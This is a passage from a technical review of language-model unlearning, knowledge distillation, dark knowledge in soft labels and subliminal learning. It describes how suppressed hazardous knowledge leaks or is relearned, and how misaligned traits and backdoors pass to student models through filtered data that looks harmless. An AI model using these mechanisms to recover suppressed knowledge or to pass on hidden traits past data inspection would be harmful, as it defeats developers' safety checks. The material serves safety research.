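Partial robustness takes less compute, but still a substantial amount. Reaching 50% on the robustness scale took about 30% of the compute of retraining. A commenter on the team's summary called this "brutally expensive" and had hoped for nearly complete robustness at 1%. A team member replied that the percentages were better treated as a comparison between noise levels than as fixed compute requirements, and that AI companies might have faster distillation techniques. A company that already planned to distil a model would also need little extra compute.

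Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with several other methods after 40 and 500 steps of relearning. Two were designed to resist fine-tuning, and another, UNDIAL, uses distillation but doesn't damage the weights first. UNDO had the best balance between retaining the wanted capability and resisting the return of the unwanted one in both settings. This fits the oracle-matching experiment, in which imitating ideal outputs was not enough to remove a capability from weights that already contained it.

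### The test on hazardous knowledge

Developers want to remove things like knowledge of dangerous pathogens, for which Korean and multiplication are convenient stand-ins. Lee and colleagues therefore tried UNDO on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about twenty times as many parameters as the one in their Korean experiment. They used maximum entropy or RMU to suppress the knowledge tested by the biology and cybersecurity parts of the benchmark, then applied UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$.

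UNDO slowed relearning for both methods on both parts of the benchmark, on average over four random seeds and against the most effective of several kinds of attack. However, the UNDO models scored an average of 4.88 points lower on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. When Lee and colleagues accounted for this loss, other methods balanced robust forgetting and retained knowledge about as well as UNDO, which had a clear advantage in the small settings.

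That makes the slower relearning hard to interpret. A model that has lost some general ability may learn everything more slowly, including hazardous biology. An attack would then take longer even if UNDO had not specifically removed biology knowledge.

Lee and colleagues attribute the disappointing balance to a lack of training. They didn't have Gemma's original training data, so they distilled on 300 million tokens of public text, mainly web pages and Wikipedia. The original corpus had two trillion tokens, so this was 0.015% of its size. When they discarded more of the weights, distillation couldn't repair the damage. MMLU accuracy was 55% for the original model and 49% at an $\alpha$ of 0.25, but it fell to 37% at 0.35 and to 25% at 0.6, the same as random guessing among four options.

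In the small settings, repairing a student with an $\alpha$ of 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining corpus for language and 20% for arithmetic. The same shares of Gemma's corpus would be 700 billion and 400 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what the WMDP experiment used. A large developer could train on that many tokens. Lee and colleagues expect that such a developer would not face the same difficulties, which is reasonable but still a prediction.

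The WMDP test also provides little evidence about fresh students. With $\alpha$ = 0.25 and no noise, the student started with the suppressed model's weights, each scaled to three quarters of its former size. The weights kept their signs and relative sizes, so the student inherited far more than the teacher's outputs. Lee and colleagues list Unlearn-and-Distill on WMDP, with a fresh student, as future work.

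### Later work

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the fresh-student result on a larger model. Several later studies test related ideas, but none of them distills a suppressed teacher into a student with random initial weights.

Some of the same researchers have also worked on controlling where a model stores knowledge as it learns. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) train a model so that knowledge of the forget domain collects in a dedicated subset of its parameters, which the developer can later delete. They tested the method by removing one language from a bilingual model and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. If the knowledge is confined to those parameters, the developer doesn't need to rebuild the rest of the network. But the developer has to decide what might need removing before pretraining begins, whereas unlearning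 and distillation can be applied after a problem is discovered.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, damage and repair a model in a way that resembles UNDO. Their method applies to facts that a model learned in fine-tuning, when its earlier weights are still available. It shrinks a copy of the model partway towards those weights and briefly retrains the copy on the retain domain. Shrinking partly undoes everything the model learned in fine-tuning, and retraining restores what the retain domain supports. The method uses the change in the copy's predictions to estimate what an oracle model would predict, then discards the copy and trains the original model towards that estimate.

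On Llama-3.2-1B, with made-up facts about fictional authors, this estimate captured about 80% of the true gap between the model and an oracle. The unlearned model also stayed close to the oracle under relearning attacks. This is encouraging evidence that partial resets can separate what a model should lose from what it should keep. But these facts were a small addition to an already trained model, and the method relied on weights that had never contained them, which don't exist for a capability acquired throughout pretraining.

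The largest of these studies also complicates using an oracle as the standard. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models of up to one billion parameters on web text after filtering out documents with medical content, which served as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. In some models they also suppressed medicine during pretraining, by taking one step of gradient ascent on removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps. A commenter on the work of Lee and colleagues had suggested a similar use of unlearning techniques during pretraining.

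Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to bring each model to the level of one trained on unfiltered data. For the billion-parameter models, the attacker needed about 0.10 million tokens to overcome filtering alone. Adding RMU after pretraining raised this to 0.15 million, and suppression during pretraining raised it to 2.09 million, about twenty times the figure for filtering alone. The loss on general text hardly changed, although the model became somewhat worse at biology questions.

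RMU thus added little protection in a model ten times the size of the language model Lee and colleagues used, but the comparison doesn't test whether a student would inherit what RMU hides. The RMU model had already trained on filtered data, so it had less medical knowledge to suppress than a model trained on unfiltered data.

The figure for suppression during pretraining matters more for fresh students. It shows that a model suppressed this way can take much longer to learn a subject than a model whose training data was filtered to remove it. Part of the gap may be due to documents that the filter missed, which could have taught the filtered model some medicine. But a student trained from the beginning on near-uniform targets for Korean is in a similar position to the suppressed model. Its slow relearning could therefore reflect an acquired resistance to learning Korean as well as a lack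 of Korean knowledge, and the experiments of Lee and colleagues don't show how much each contributed.

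## How much hidden knowledge can soft labels carry?

Soft labels include the probabilities of answers the teacher doesn't choose, such as Sydney and Melbourne when it answers "Canberra". Researchers call the information in these probabilities "dark knowledge".

Soft labels from an ordinary teacher can carry a lot of hidden knowledge, including arbitrary facts that are absent from the student's transfer data. After a teacher has undergone unlearning, its probabilities still contain measurable traces of the knowledge it suppresses, but hardly anyone has tested whether a student can learn from those traces.

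### Temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, explain dark knowledge with an image classifier. The classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times higher than the one for a carrot. These ratios show how the teacher generalises. The difficulty is that such small numbers have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues added a temperature $T$ to the softmax function:

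$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for answer $i$. Suppose a teacher gives three answers the logits 10, 6 and 0. At the usual temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 0.982, 0.018 and 0.00005. At a temperature of 5 they are 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09. The order stays the same, but the third answer's probability is now large enough to matter.

Raising the temperature changes what the student is penalised for, but it doesn't add information, because anyone who has the exact probabilities at one temperature can calculate them at any other. If a student matches the teacher's first two logits but gives the third answer a logit of 3 instead of 0, its KL divergence from the teacher is about 0.0007 at a temperature of 1 and 0.017 at a temperature of 5, roughly 23 times as much.

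At very high temperatures, distillation comes close to matching the logits themselves. If both models' logits average zero, the slope of the training loss with respect to the student's logit $z_i$ is approximately

$$\frac{z_i - v_i}{N T^2},$$

where $v_i$ is the teacher's logit and $N$ is the number of possible answers. An error of a given size then counts equally for a likely answer and a very unlikely one. Hinton and colleagues were unsure whether this is desirable, since very low logits may hold useful knowledge or mere noise. Their smallest students, with 30 units in each of two layers, did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4.

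### A digit the student never saw

The best-known demonstration of dark knowledge is from the same paper. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, then distilled it into a smaller one after removing every 3 from the student's transfer data. The soft labels still included the teacher's probability that each 2, 5 or 8 was a 3.

The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it recognised about 87% of the threes. Most of the errors occurred because the student's bias for 3, a constant added to that digit's score, was much too low. It had become too low because 3 was never the right answer in training. Hinton and colleagues raised the bias by 3.5, an amount they chose to give the best test results. The total fell to 109 errors, 14 of them on threes, so the student recognised 98.6% of the threes.

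Another student, trained on transfer data containing only 7s and 8s, misclassified 47.3% of the test images. Lowering its biases for those two digits by 7.6 cut the error rate to 13.2%.

The bias correction matters for anyone testing a student for hidden knowledge, because accuracy without it can greatly understate what the student has learned. The student trained on 7s and 8s seemed poor at recognising the other digits, but changing two biases showed that it had already learned most of what it needed to recognise them.

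However, a 3 shares curves with an 8 and a 2, so the teacher's probabilities for those digits contain some information about its shape. An arbitrary fact, such as the combination of a safe, has no such resemblance to anything else, and we can't tell from this experiment whether soft labels would carry it.

### Facts that can only be memorised

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, removed all such resemblance by using random labels. They scattered points on a plane, randomly assigned each point one of three labels, and trained a small teacher network until it got every label right. No rule connects a point's position with its label, so the teacher could only memorise the labels.

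The students trained on 60% of the points and were tested on the other 40%. Students that received only the correct labels were right about 30% of the time on the held-out points, no better than guessing, while those that received the teacher's soft labels were right about 50% of the time. With twenty possible labels, a larger network and a temperature of 20, accuracy was about 6% with only the correct labels and 66% with soft labels.

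This is possible because the teacher fits a single function to all the points at once instead of storing each label separately. Fitting a point that is held out from the student therefore changes the teacher's logits at the points around it. A student that matches those logits closely enough will also reproduce the function's shape near the held-out point, and so predict the label of a point it never saw.

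### When the whole teacher becomes recoverable

In a very simple network, the teacher's logits can reveal all of its weights. For example, suppose a teacher has two weights, 3 and −1, and computes its logit by multiplying each weight by one of two input numbers and adding the results. A positive logit means "yes" and a negative one means "no". The input (1, 0) gives a logit of 3, and (1, 1) gives 2. From these two logits, a student can calculate both weights, and then the teacher's logit for (0, 1), which is −1, or "no". The first two "yes" answers alone would not be enough to determine the third answer.

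In general, a teacher of this type with $d$ weights becomes fully recoverable once the student has $d$ logits. If the teacher memorised $n$ items and the student trains on a fraction $\rho$ of them, the threshold is

$$\rho n \ge d, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{n}{d} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

The teacher can memorise random yes-or-no labels for at most about $2d$ items. So between $d/\rho$ and $2d$ items, the teacher gets every label right and the student can recover all the labels withheld from it. Behrens and Zdeborová confirmed this with 1,600 weights. When the teacher had memorised about 2,000 items and the student had the logits for 80% of them, the student got at least 99% of the other 400 or so right. With fewer than $d/\rho$ items, the student recovered some of the withheld labels, and more as the number of items grew.

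Networks with a hidden layer behaved less smoothly. In some settings the student first memorised its soft labels one by one, which gave it a modest advantage on held-out items. With enough data, its accuracy then jumped to 100% on both training and held-out items. Behrens and Zdeborová interpret these as two solutions, one that stores the soft labels and one that reproduces the teacher's function.

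They also tested which parts of a soft label carry the information. With 100 classes, they removed every example of one class from the student's training data, as in the omitted-digit experiment, and the student still did well on that class. When they kept those examples but set the class's probability to zero in the soft labels of examples from every other class, accuracy on the class fell sharply. The student had learned about the class mainly from examples of other classes.

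Setting even the smallest of the 100 probabilities to zero seriously harmed the student in cases where it would otherwise have recovered the teacher. Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that the common practice of training on only the most probable answers may therefore block this kind of transfer. That is plausible, but their test probably exaggerates the effect. At a temperature of 20, the smallest probability is not close to zero, so replacing it with zero gives the student a false target as well as withholding the true one. A method that ignored the missing entries might do less damage.

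### Sums and random sequences

Experiments with random labels don't show whether a student would pick up a teacher's memories when there is also a rule to learn. Behrens and Zdeborová tested this with addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap around at 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums. Such a network memorises its training sums long before it learns the rule, so by stopping training early they obtained teachers that answered every training sum correctly but got most others wrong.

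Students then trained on part of the 3,830 sums a teacher had trained on. At a temperature of 10, they did better on the rest of those sums than on sums new to the teacher. When the students' part was large enough, they got all the rest right but still failed on the new sums, as the teacher did. They must have acquired the teacher's memory of particular sums, because if they had worked out the rule, they would have done well on both sets.

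At a temperature of 0.1, the soft labels were almost the same as ordinary labels, and the students no longer depended on the teacher. Some even learned the rule that their teacher had failed to learn. At a high temperature, the students inherited this failure along with what the teacher had memorized.

The test closest to a real language model used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes. With the temperature set to 20, students trained on the teacher's soft labels for 20%, 50% or 80% of the sequences. They correctly classified 21.3%, 52.4% and 65.2% of the remaining sequences, respectively, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing.

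These figures come from a set-up that favoured transfer. The teacher and students were the same size and started from a pretrained GPT-2, and shared starting weights are known to matter in subliminal learning. The students also trained on the same kind of input they were tested on, with soft labels that covered every possible answer. Even so, no GPT-2 student recovered its teacher completely.

### A harmless sentence that reveals a secret

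Addie Foote, who worked on the study by Lee and colleagues, has described how the same thing could happen with ordinary text. Suppose a company has data centres in Leeds and Turin, and a developer doesn't want the student to know about the one in Leeds. The developer deletes every sentence that mentions the Leeds site from the transfer data, but keeps "The company's data centre is in Turin".

The teacher learned about both sites, so after "The company's data centre is in" it might give 50% to Turin and 45% to Leeds. If the student trains on the text alone, its target is Turin. With soft labels, Leeds is almost as probable as Turin in the target, so the student can learn the secret from a sentence that doesn't mention Leeds.

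Filtering the text can't prevent this, because the sentence contains nothing to filter out. The developer would have to inspect the teacher's probabilities at every position, and Foote points out that checking only the most probable token would not be enough. The problem is easier to see in sequence distillation, where the teacher writes the sentence itself. It will name Leeds nearly half the time, and an ordinary filter can catch those sentences.

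A developer who knows the secret could delete Leeds from the soft labels instead. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, do something similar for models that process both images and text. Their teacher is a frozen copy of the original model with an instruction to treat the target information as unavailable. Even with this instruction, the teacher tended to complete a forgotten answer once the text contained its beginning, so they set the probability of the target tokens to zero and rescaled the rest. In the example, Turin would rise from 50% to about 91%. This works only for answers the developer can list in advance, and a zero for Leeds might look odd if every other city has a small probability.

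### These teachers had not been unlearned

In all of these cases, the teacher would have produced the missing information when given the relevant input. Hinton's teacher recognised 3s, the teachers in the random-label experiments could output every label, and Foote's hypothetical teacher would output "Leeds". The examples show how much soft labels can carry when the developer limits only the transfer data, but not how much remains after unlearning, which changes the probabilities the student would learn from.

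Unlearning could in principle keep hidden knowledge from reaching the student, even if some remains in the teacher. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) derives separate limits for the information in a model's outputs and in its internal activations. The limit for outputs can be very small while the one for activations stays well above zero, and a fresh student receives only the outputs.

Researchers disagree about whether real methods come close to this on harmless text. In an online discussion of Lee and colleagues' work, another researcher guessed that a model treated with RMU produces noise on text it recognises as harmful and otherwise behaves almost exactly like the original. If so, the model would still give Leeds a high probability in the Turin sentence unless it recognised that sentence as harmful. Foote agreed about the noise but suspected that small differences on harmless text were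 important, though neither of them had tested their view.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence by comparing models' probabilities word by word before and after unlearning. In a sentence such as "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", most of the change was at the word that states the fact. This fits the view that unlearning acts narrowly. But the comparison covered responses to questions about forgotten facts, and in the Turin sentence the secret would leak at the sort of position where unlearning has most effect.

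### How much probability forgotten answers keep

Measuring what remains requires a baseline, because a model can guess many answers it never learned. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of questions about made-up authors. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that even a model trained without the forget set often answers that set's questions correctly, perhaps because the authors it did train on are similar to those left out.

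*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) measured the average probability a model gives to the words that carry the answer. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, it was 0.957 before unlearning and 0.415 in a model that never trained on the authors to be forgotten, who made up 10% of the total. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, reduced it to 0.578. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which weakens its penalty as the answer becomes less likely, reduced it to 0.568, removing about 70% of the excess over the model that never trained on those authors. When the forget set was 5% of the authors, gradient ascent reduced the probability to 0.309, below the 0.384 of a model that never trained on them, while NPO left it at 0.526.

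A user would often miss this remainder. Evaluators commonly use greedy decoding, in which the model picks its most probable token each time, and this hides any answer in second place. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) showed that sampling from the model's probabilities recovers much of the apparently forgotten information. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) extended this by measuring how often at least one of several sampled responses contains the forgotten answer. The table gives its results on TOFU. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and RULE is the paper's own method, which repeatedly samples from the model and adds any leaks to the forget set.

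| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. Their case is weaker than it sounds, because a model that never had the knowledge (second row) produced the answer in 62% of cases given 128 attempts. Most of what NPO appears to leak is therefore guessable. Leakage still exceeds this baseline by about 12 percentage points for NPO and 21 for gradient difference.

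They found a similar rise with repeated sampling for RMU on the biology part of WMDP. The rise means little when the model chose among four options, since eight random guesses would include the right one 90% of the time. Leakage also rose when the model answered freely and another model judged its answers. That is better evidence, though they did not include a never-trained model for comparison. The NPO model showed no leakage on WMDP because it produced gibberish.

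Averages over whole answers also hide where the knowledge remains. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gave unlearned models the opening words of an answer, leaving out only the forgotten name. The models then produced the name about 90% of the time, far more often than when they had to write the opening themselves. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard phrasing that led up to the name. This matters for distillation because the teacher usually scores existing text. If the transfer data contains the opening words, the teacher's next soft label may give the name nearly as much probability as it had before unlearning, even though the teacher would not have written those words itself.

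*Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) found a comparable mismatch in models that write out their reasoning. After unlearning, the models solved fewer problems and gave lower probability to the steps of the correct solution. But they gave higher probability to the correct final answer, in one case by a factor of about 2.7 per token.

Knowledge can also remain in the alternatives to a forgotten answer. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) considers a method that lowers the logit of one token and leaves the others alone. The ratios among the other tokens don't change, so fully suppressing a token with probability $p_t$ raises every other probability from $p$ to $p/(1-p_t)$. If a model gave 70% to "doctor" and 25% to "physician", suppressing "doctor" would raise "physician" to 83%. This is a simplification, because changing the weights shifts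 other logits too, but it explains how a developer can suppress a word and leave its meaning in the soft labels.

### Answers that become too unlikely

RULE's near-zero leakage in the table is not necessarily the best result, because a model that never learned the answers scores 62%. To examine this kind of gap, Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small models the birth cities of fictional people, made them forget some, and compared the probability they gave each forgotten city with the probability an oracle model gave it. On GPT-2, the oracle typically gave the correct city a probability of about one in 8,000. After NPO, the probability was less than one in 200 trillion.

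Some of this was general damage, because NPO also lowered the probabilities for people no model had learned about. After correcting for that damage, the forgotten cities were still about 2,400 to 16,000 times less likely than they should have been. Every unlearned model showed the effect, including those in which a simple classifier could no longer find the city in the activations. Kaleem notes that *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), by Yang and Yeung, reports the same pattern elsewhere, with forgotten answers about 17 times less likely than in a model that never learned them.

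Chen and colleagues call such a conspicuously low ranking "anti-knowledge" because it can still reveal the answer. They require a properly unlearned model to rank the correct answer neither first nor last. Kaleem's comparison needs an oracle model, so it doesn't show how often someone could identify the right city from the unlearned model alone.

Whether a student would acquire anti-knowledge probably depends on the temperature. Suppose a suppressed city has a logit 24 below that of the most likely city, while an ordinary wrong answer is 10 below. At a temperature of 1, both probabilities are so small that training barely separates them. At a temperature of 20, the suppressed city gets 30% of the leading city's probability and the ordinary wrong answer gets 61%, and the student would learn the difference. High-temperature distillation could thus pass on which answers the developer tried to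 remove. This follows from the softmax formula, but none of these studies tested it.

The random-label experiments suggest a way to test whether suppressed knowledge reaches a student. A teacher could memorise random labels, undergo unlearning on a tenth of them, and then supply soft labels for the rest to a fresh student. A second student would learn from a teacher that was never trained on that tenth. If the first student did better on that tenth, or ranked its correct labels last unusually often, the suppressed knowledge must have reached it through the soft labels for other items. Repeating the comparison at several temperatures, and with only the teacher's most probable answers, would show which forms of distillation transfer the knowledge.

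## How can data unrelated to a trait transmit it?

A language model can come to favour owls by training on lists of numbers written by another model that favours them. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), using a student that started from the same model as the teacher. This is stranger than the transfer of dark knowledge, where the teacher's probabilities for a 2 or an 8 held clues to the shape of a 3. Numbers have no evident connection with owls, and the student needs only sampled text, not soft labels.

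In these experiments, the trait is easy to see in the teacher, which names owls whenever someone asks about animals. The experiments are still relevant to hidden knowledge because nothing in the transfer data shows the trait, so a developer who inspects the data won't find it.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues made a teacher by telling a model in its system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation, that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continued short lists of random numbers, and a filter discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers in a strict format. They fine-tuned the original model, without the system prompt, on the remaining replies and asked for its favourite animal in many different phrasings.

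They compared the owl teacher's student with the original model and with a second student trained on numbers from the same model without a system prompt. The second comparison matters because fine-tuning on any numbers can change what a model says about animals. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such shifts after neutral fine-tuning. The owl teacher's student favoured owls more than either control did, and experiments with other animals and with trees gave the same result.

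The size of the effect varies a great deal. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured it for cats in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The model named cats in 2.0% of its answers before training and in 67.7% afterwards, averaged over six runs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the same model and number of examples but measured 39.0% for cats. For owls they measured 10.9%, compared with 1.3% before training.

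Cloud and colleagues found that more worrying traits, such as misalignment, could pass in the same way. One misaligned teacher gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Students trained on its numbers also became misaligned, even when the filter also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked harmless. The student trained on this reasoning still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Preferences also passed through computer code. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding to skills and backdoors.

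Cloud and colleagues read many examples of the numbers and found no hints of the trait that the filter had missed. Such a hint might be a cat-loving teacher writing 9 more often because cats proverbially have nine lives. Language models that they asked to detect the trait did not do so reliably either. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher also changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student that started from Qwen2.5, and a hint whose meaning is widely known should have affected both students.

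GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o transmitted preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier checkpoint. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version of the study that *Nature* published in April 2026, says transmission occurs when the teacher and student have the same base model or "behaviourally matched" ones.

### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

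Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain why the shared starting point matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights of both models, and let $\Delta$ be the change that training has made to the teacher's weights. For a given input $x$, let $J$ be the matrix of slopes at $\theta_0$, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each weight on each output. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by approximately

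$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta) - f(x;\theta_0) \approx J\Delta.$$

Suppose the student's loss is half the squared distance between these outputs. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the student's weights by

$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta.$$

The inner product of two changes is positive when they point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in opposite ones. Here it is

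$$\Delta^{\top}\delta = \eta\,\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so a small enough step never takes the student away from the teacher. With soft labels and KL divergence, softmax adds another factor between $J^{\top}$ and $J$, but the result still cannot be negative. With sampled text, the guarantee holds on average over the samples.

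Suppose a network has two weights, and training changed the teacher's by (2, 1). On some unrelated input, the output rises with the first weight and falls equally fast with the second, so $J$ is (1, −1). The teacher's output is then 1 higher than the student's. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's weights change by (0.1, −0.1). This moves the first weight toward the teacher's and the second away from it, but the first change has the larger effect, so the distance between the two models' weights falls from 2.24 to 2.20.

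The argument holds on any input because $J$ appears twice. The teacher's change reaches the output through certain weights, and the student's update carries the difference in outputs back through the same weights, with the same signs. The input only determines which weights take part, so it can be a list of numbers or random noise. If the teacher's change has no effect on the output, $J\Delta$ is zero and the student's weights don't change, consistent with the earlier argument about two teachers with identical outputs.

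This cancellation does not occur for a student with different starting weights. That student has its own matrix $J_S$, and the gap $r$ between its outputs and the teacher's reflects every difference between the two networks, not only $\Delta$. Its step is $\eta J_S^{\top} r$, whose inner product with $\Delta$, $\eta\,(J_S\Delta)\cdot r$, can be positive or negative. In the example, a student with a $J_S$ of (−1, 1) and the same output gap would move by (−0.1, 0.1), against the teacher's change. The trait may still pass, though the theorem gives no reason to expect it. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Through Noise* that matching output layers can be enough in a small network.

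Moving towards the teacher's weights also does not necessarily give the student a particular trait. It does if the teacher acquired the trait in a single small gradient step, because $\Delta$ then points in the direction that most strengthens the trait. After longer training, $\Delta$ combines everything the teacher has learned since it had the student's weights. If the teacher learned a secret and then underwent unlearning, $\Delta$ could include both the secret and its suppression.

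The theorem doesn't cover the owl experiment, because a system prompt doesn't change any weights. $\Delta$ is therefore zero for a prompted teacher, even though its outputs differ from the student's. Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned some teachers to have a trait, and the theorem fits these better. But developers usually train language models with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which scale each weight's step separately. If such an optimiser made the second weight's step five times larger in the example, the student would move by (0.1, −0.5) and end up further from the teacher. The theorem shows why unrelated data can transmit a trait, but doesn't guarantee that it will in a real language model.

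### Recognising digits from noise

A simpler experiment by Cloud and colleagues is closer to the theorem. The student learns to match only the teacher's auxiliary (spare) outputs on random noise, as in the design already described for Chauhan and Shah's network.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. With three auxiliary outputs, the students recognised 55.3% of real digits on average, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give 10%.

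The theorem covers only the first step, so Kitkana and Arora measured how closely later steps aligned with the direction that would most improve digit recognition. The alignment was positive on 78% of steps but very weak, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They then trained students again, removing the part of each step that pointed in the helpful direction. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the students matched the auxiliary outputs just as well as before.

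This is good evidence that the weak alignment causes the transfer. The test is slightly lopsided because it kept the steps that harmed recognition, which may have cancelled some learning by other means. It also shows that a student can imitate its teacher equally well whether or not it acquires the skill, so the quality of the imitation doesn't reveal whether a trait has transferred.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, follow the student's predictions instead of its weights. Let $A$ contain the slopes of the ten class outputs on a picture of a digit, and $B$ those of the auxiliary outputs on a noise image. Suppose the teacher took one training step on the picture, with learning rate $\eta_T$, and let $g$ be the slope of its loss with respect to the class outputs. Its change was then $\Delta = -\eta_T A^{\top} g$. Substituting this into the student's step $\eta B^{\top}B\Delta$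 gives the change in the student's own class outputs:

$$A\,\delta = -\eta\,\eta_T\, M M^{\top} g, \qquad M = AB^{\top}.$$

The matrix $M$, which Li and colleagues call a cross-task kernel, measures how much the two sets of outputs depend on the same weights. The direction $-g$ favours the correct digit, and multiplying it by $MM^{\top}$ can shrink or turn it but never reverse it. If the two sets of outputs share no weights, $M$ is zero and the student learns nothing about digits.

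Two predictions follow from this account but not from the theorem. First, more auxiliary outputs should improve transfer, because with three of them, one noise image can move the ten class outputs in at most three independent directions. Second, noise should work better than structured images, because it activates more of the network and so overlaps with more of what digit classification depends on. Li and colleagues report confirming both predictions in experiments. However, the limit on directions applies to each image, and different images can supply different directions. Brockers and colleagues reached about 83% accuracy with a single auxiliary output and many noise images.

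Like the theorem, the kernel account is exact only for one training step, and its symmetry breaks down over longer training. Li and colleagues argue that a helpful component persists, which fits Kitkana and Arora's measurements. Their experiments used small networks with separate outputs for each task, whereas a language model uses the same outputs for numbers and animals.

### Which tokens carry the signal

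Zur and colleagues proposed an early explanation for language models, in which some pairs of tokens are entangled, so that making "owl" more probable also makes "087" more probable. A teacher that prefers owls would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would develop a stronger preference for owls. Blank and colleagues report that when Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026), the preference still passed to the student.

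Schrodi and colleagues attribute the transfer to divergence tokens, which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. For example, after "145, 267," an owl-loving teacher's most probable next digit might be 4, while a cat-loving teacher's might be 5. According to Brockers and colleagues, about 5% of tokens carry most of the signal, and Nief and colleagues report that excluding these tokens from training eliminates the effect.

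A later experiment, reported in the LessWrong post *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, supports this account. Students that trained twice on about 26,000 different lists acquired the preference more strongly than students that trained up to 40 times on the same 10,000 lists. New lists supply divergence tokens that repeating the old ones does not. Each token may be compatible with many traits, but only the teacher's actual trait is compatible with all of them.

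Divergence tokens show where the signal lies in the data, but explaining why imitating them should produce a preference for owls requires examining the student's internals.

### A transferred steering vector

A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues argue that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generates.

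The teacher's vector was the average difference between its activations with and without the trait prompt when it was asked for numbers. The student's vector was the average difference between its activations and the original model's. The two vectors became closely aligned during training, but the vector of a student trained on neutral numbers showed little alignment with the teacher's.

Alignment alone doesn't show that the vector matters, so they intervened at both ends:

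| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Steer the teacher with its vector and omit the trait prompt | The student still acquires the trait |
| Keep the trait prompt but remove the vector while the teacher writes numbers | The trait almost entirely fails to pass |
| Add the student's vector to the original model, without any training | The model shows the trait |
| Reset the student's activations along its vector to their original values | More than half of the trait disappears |

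Adding a cat vector to a model makes it talk about cats. Because of the way that model's weights happen to be arranged, the vector also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. Filtering removes every mention of cats from the data but leaves the effect on numbers. The student can imitate that effect by learning the vector, which also gives it the liking for cats. Adding a constant vector is equivalent to changing some constant terms in the network, which also suggests how the theorem's logic could apply to a prompted teacher even though its weights are unchanged.

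The account predicts which traits will pass to the student. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on Qwen2.5-7B and found that students generally learned to prefer the animals whose vectors most changed the original model's preferences (a correlation of 0.75). Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students learned none of these preferences. Students also learned random vectors, which correspond to no trait, so a student may acquire a change from its teacher that questions about its preferences would never reveal.

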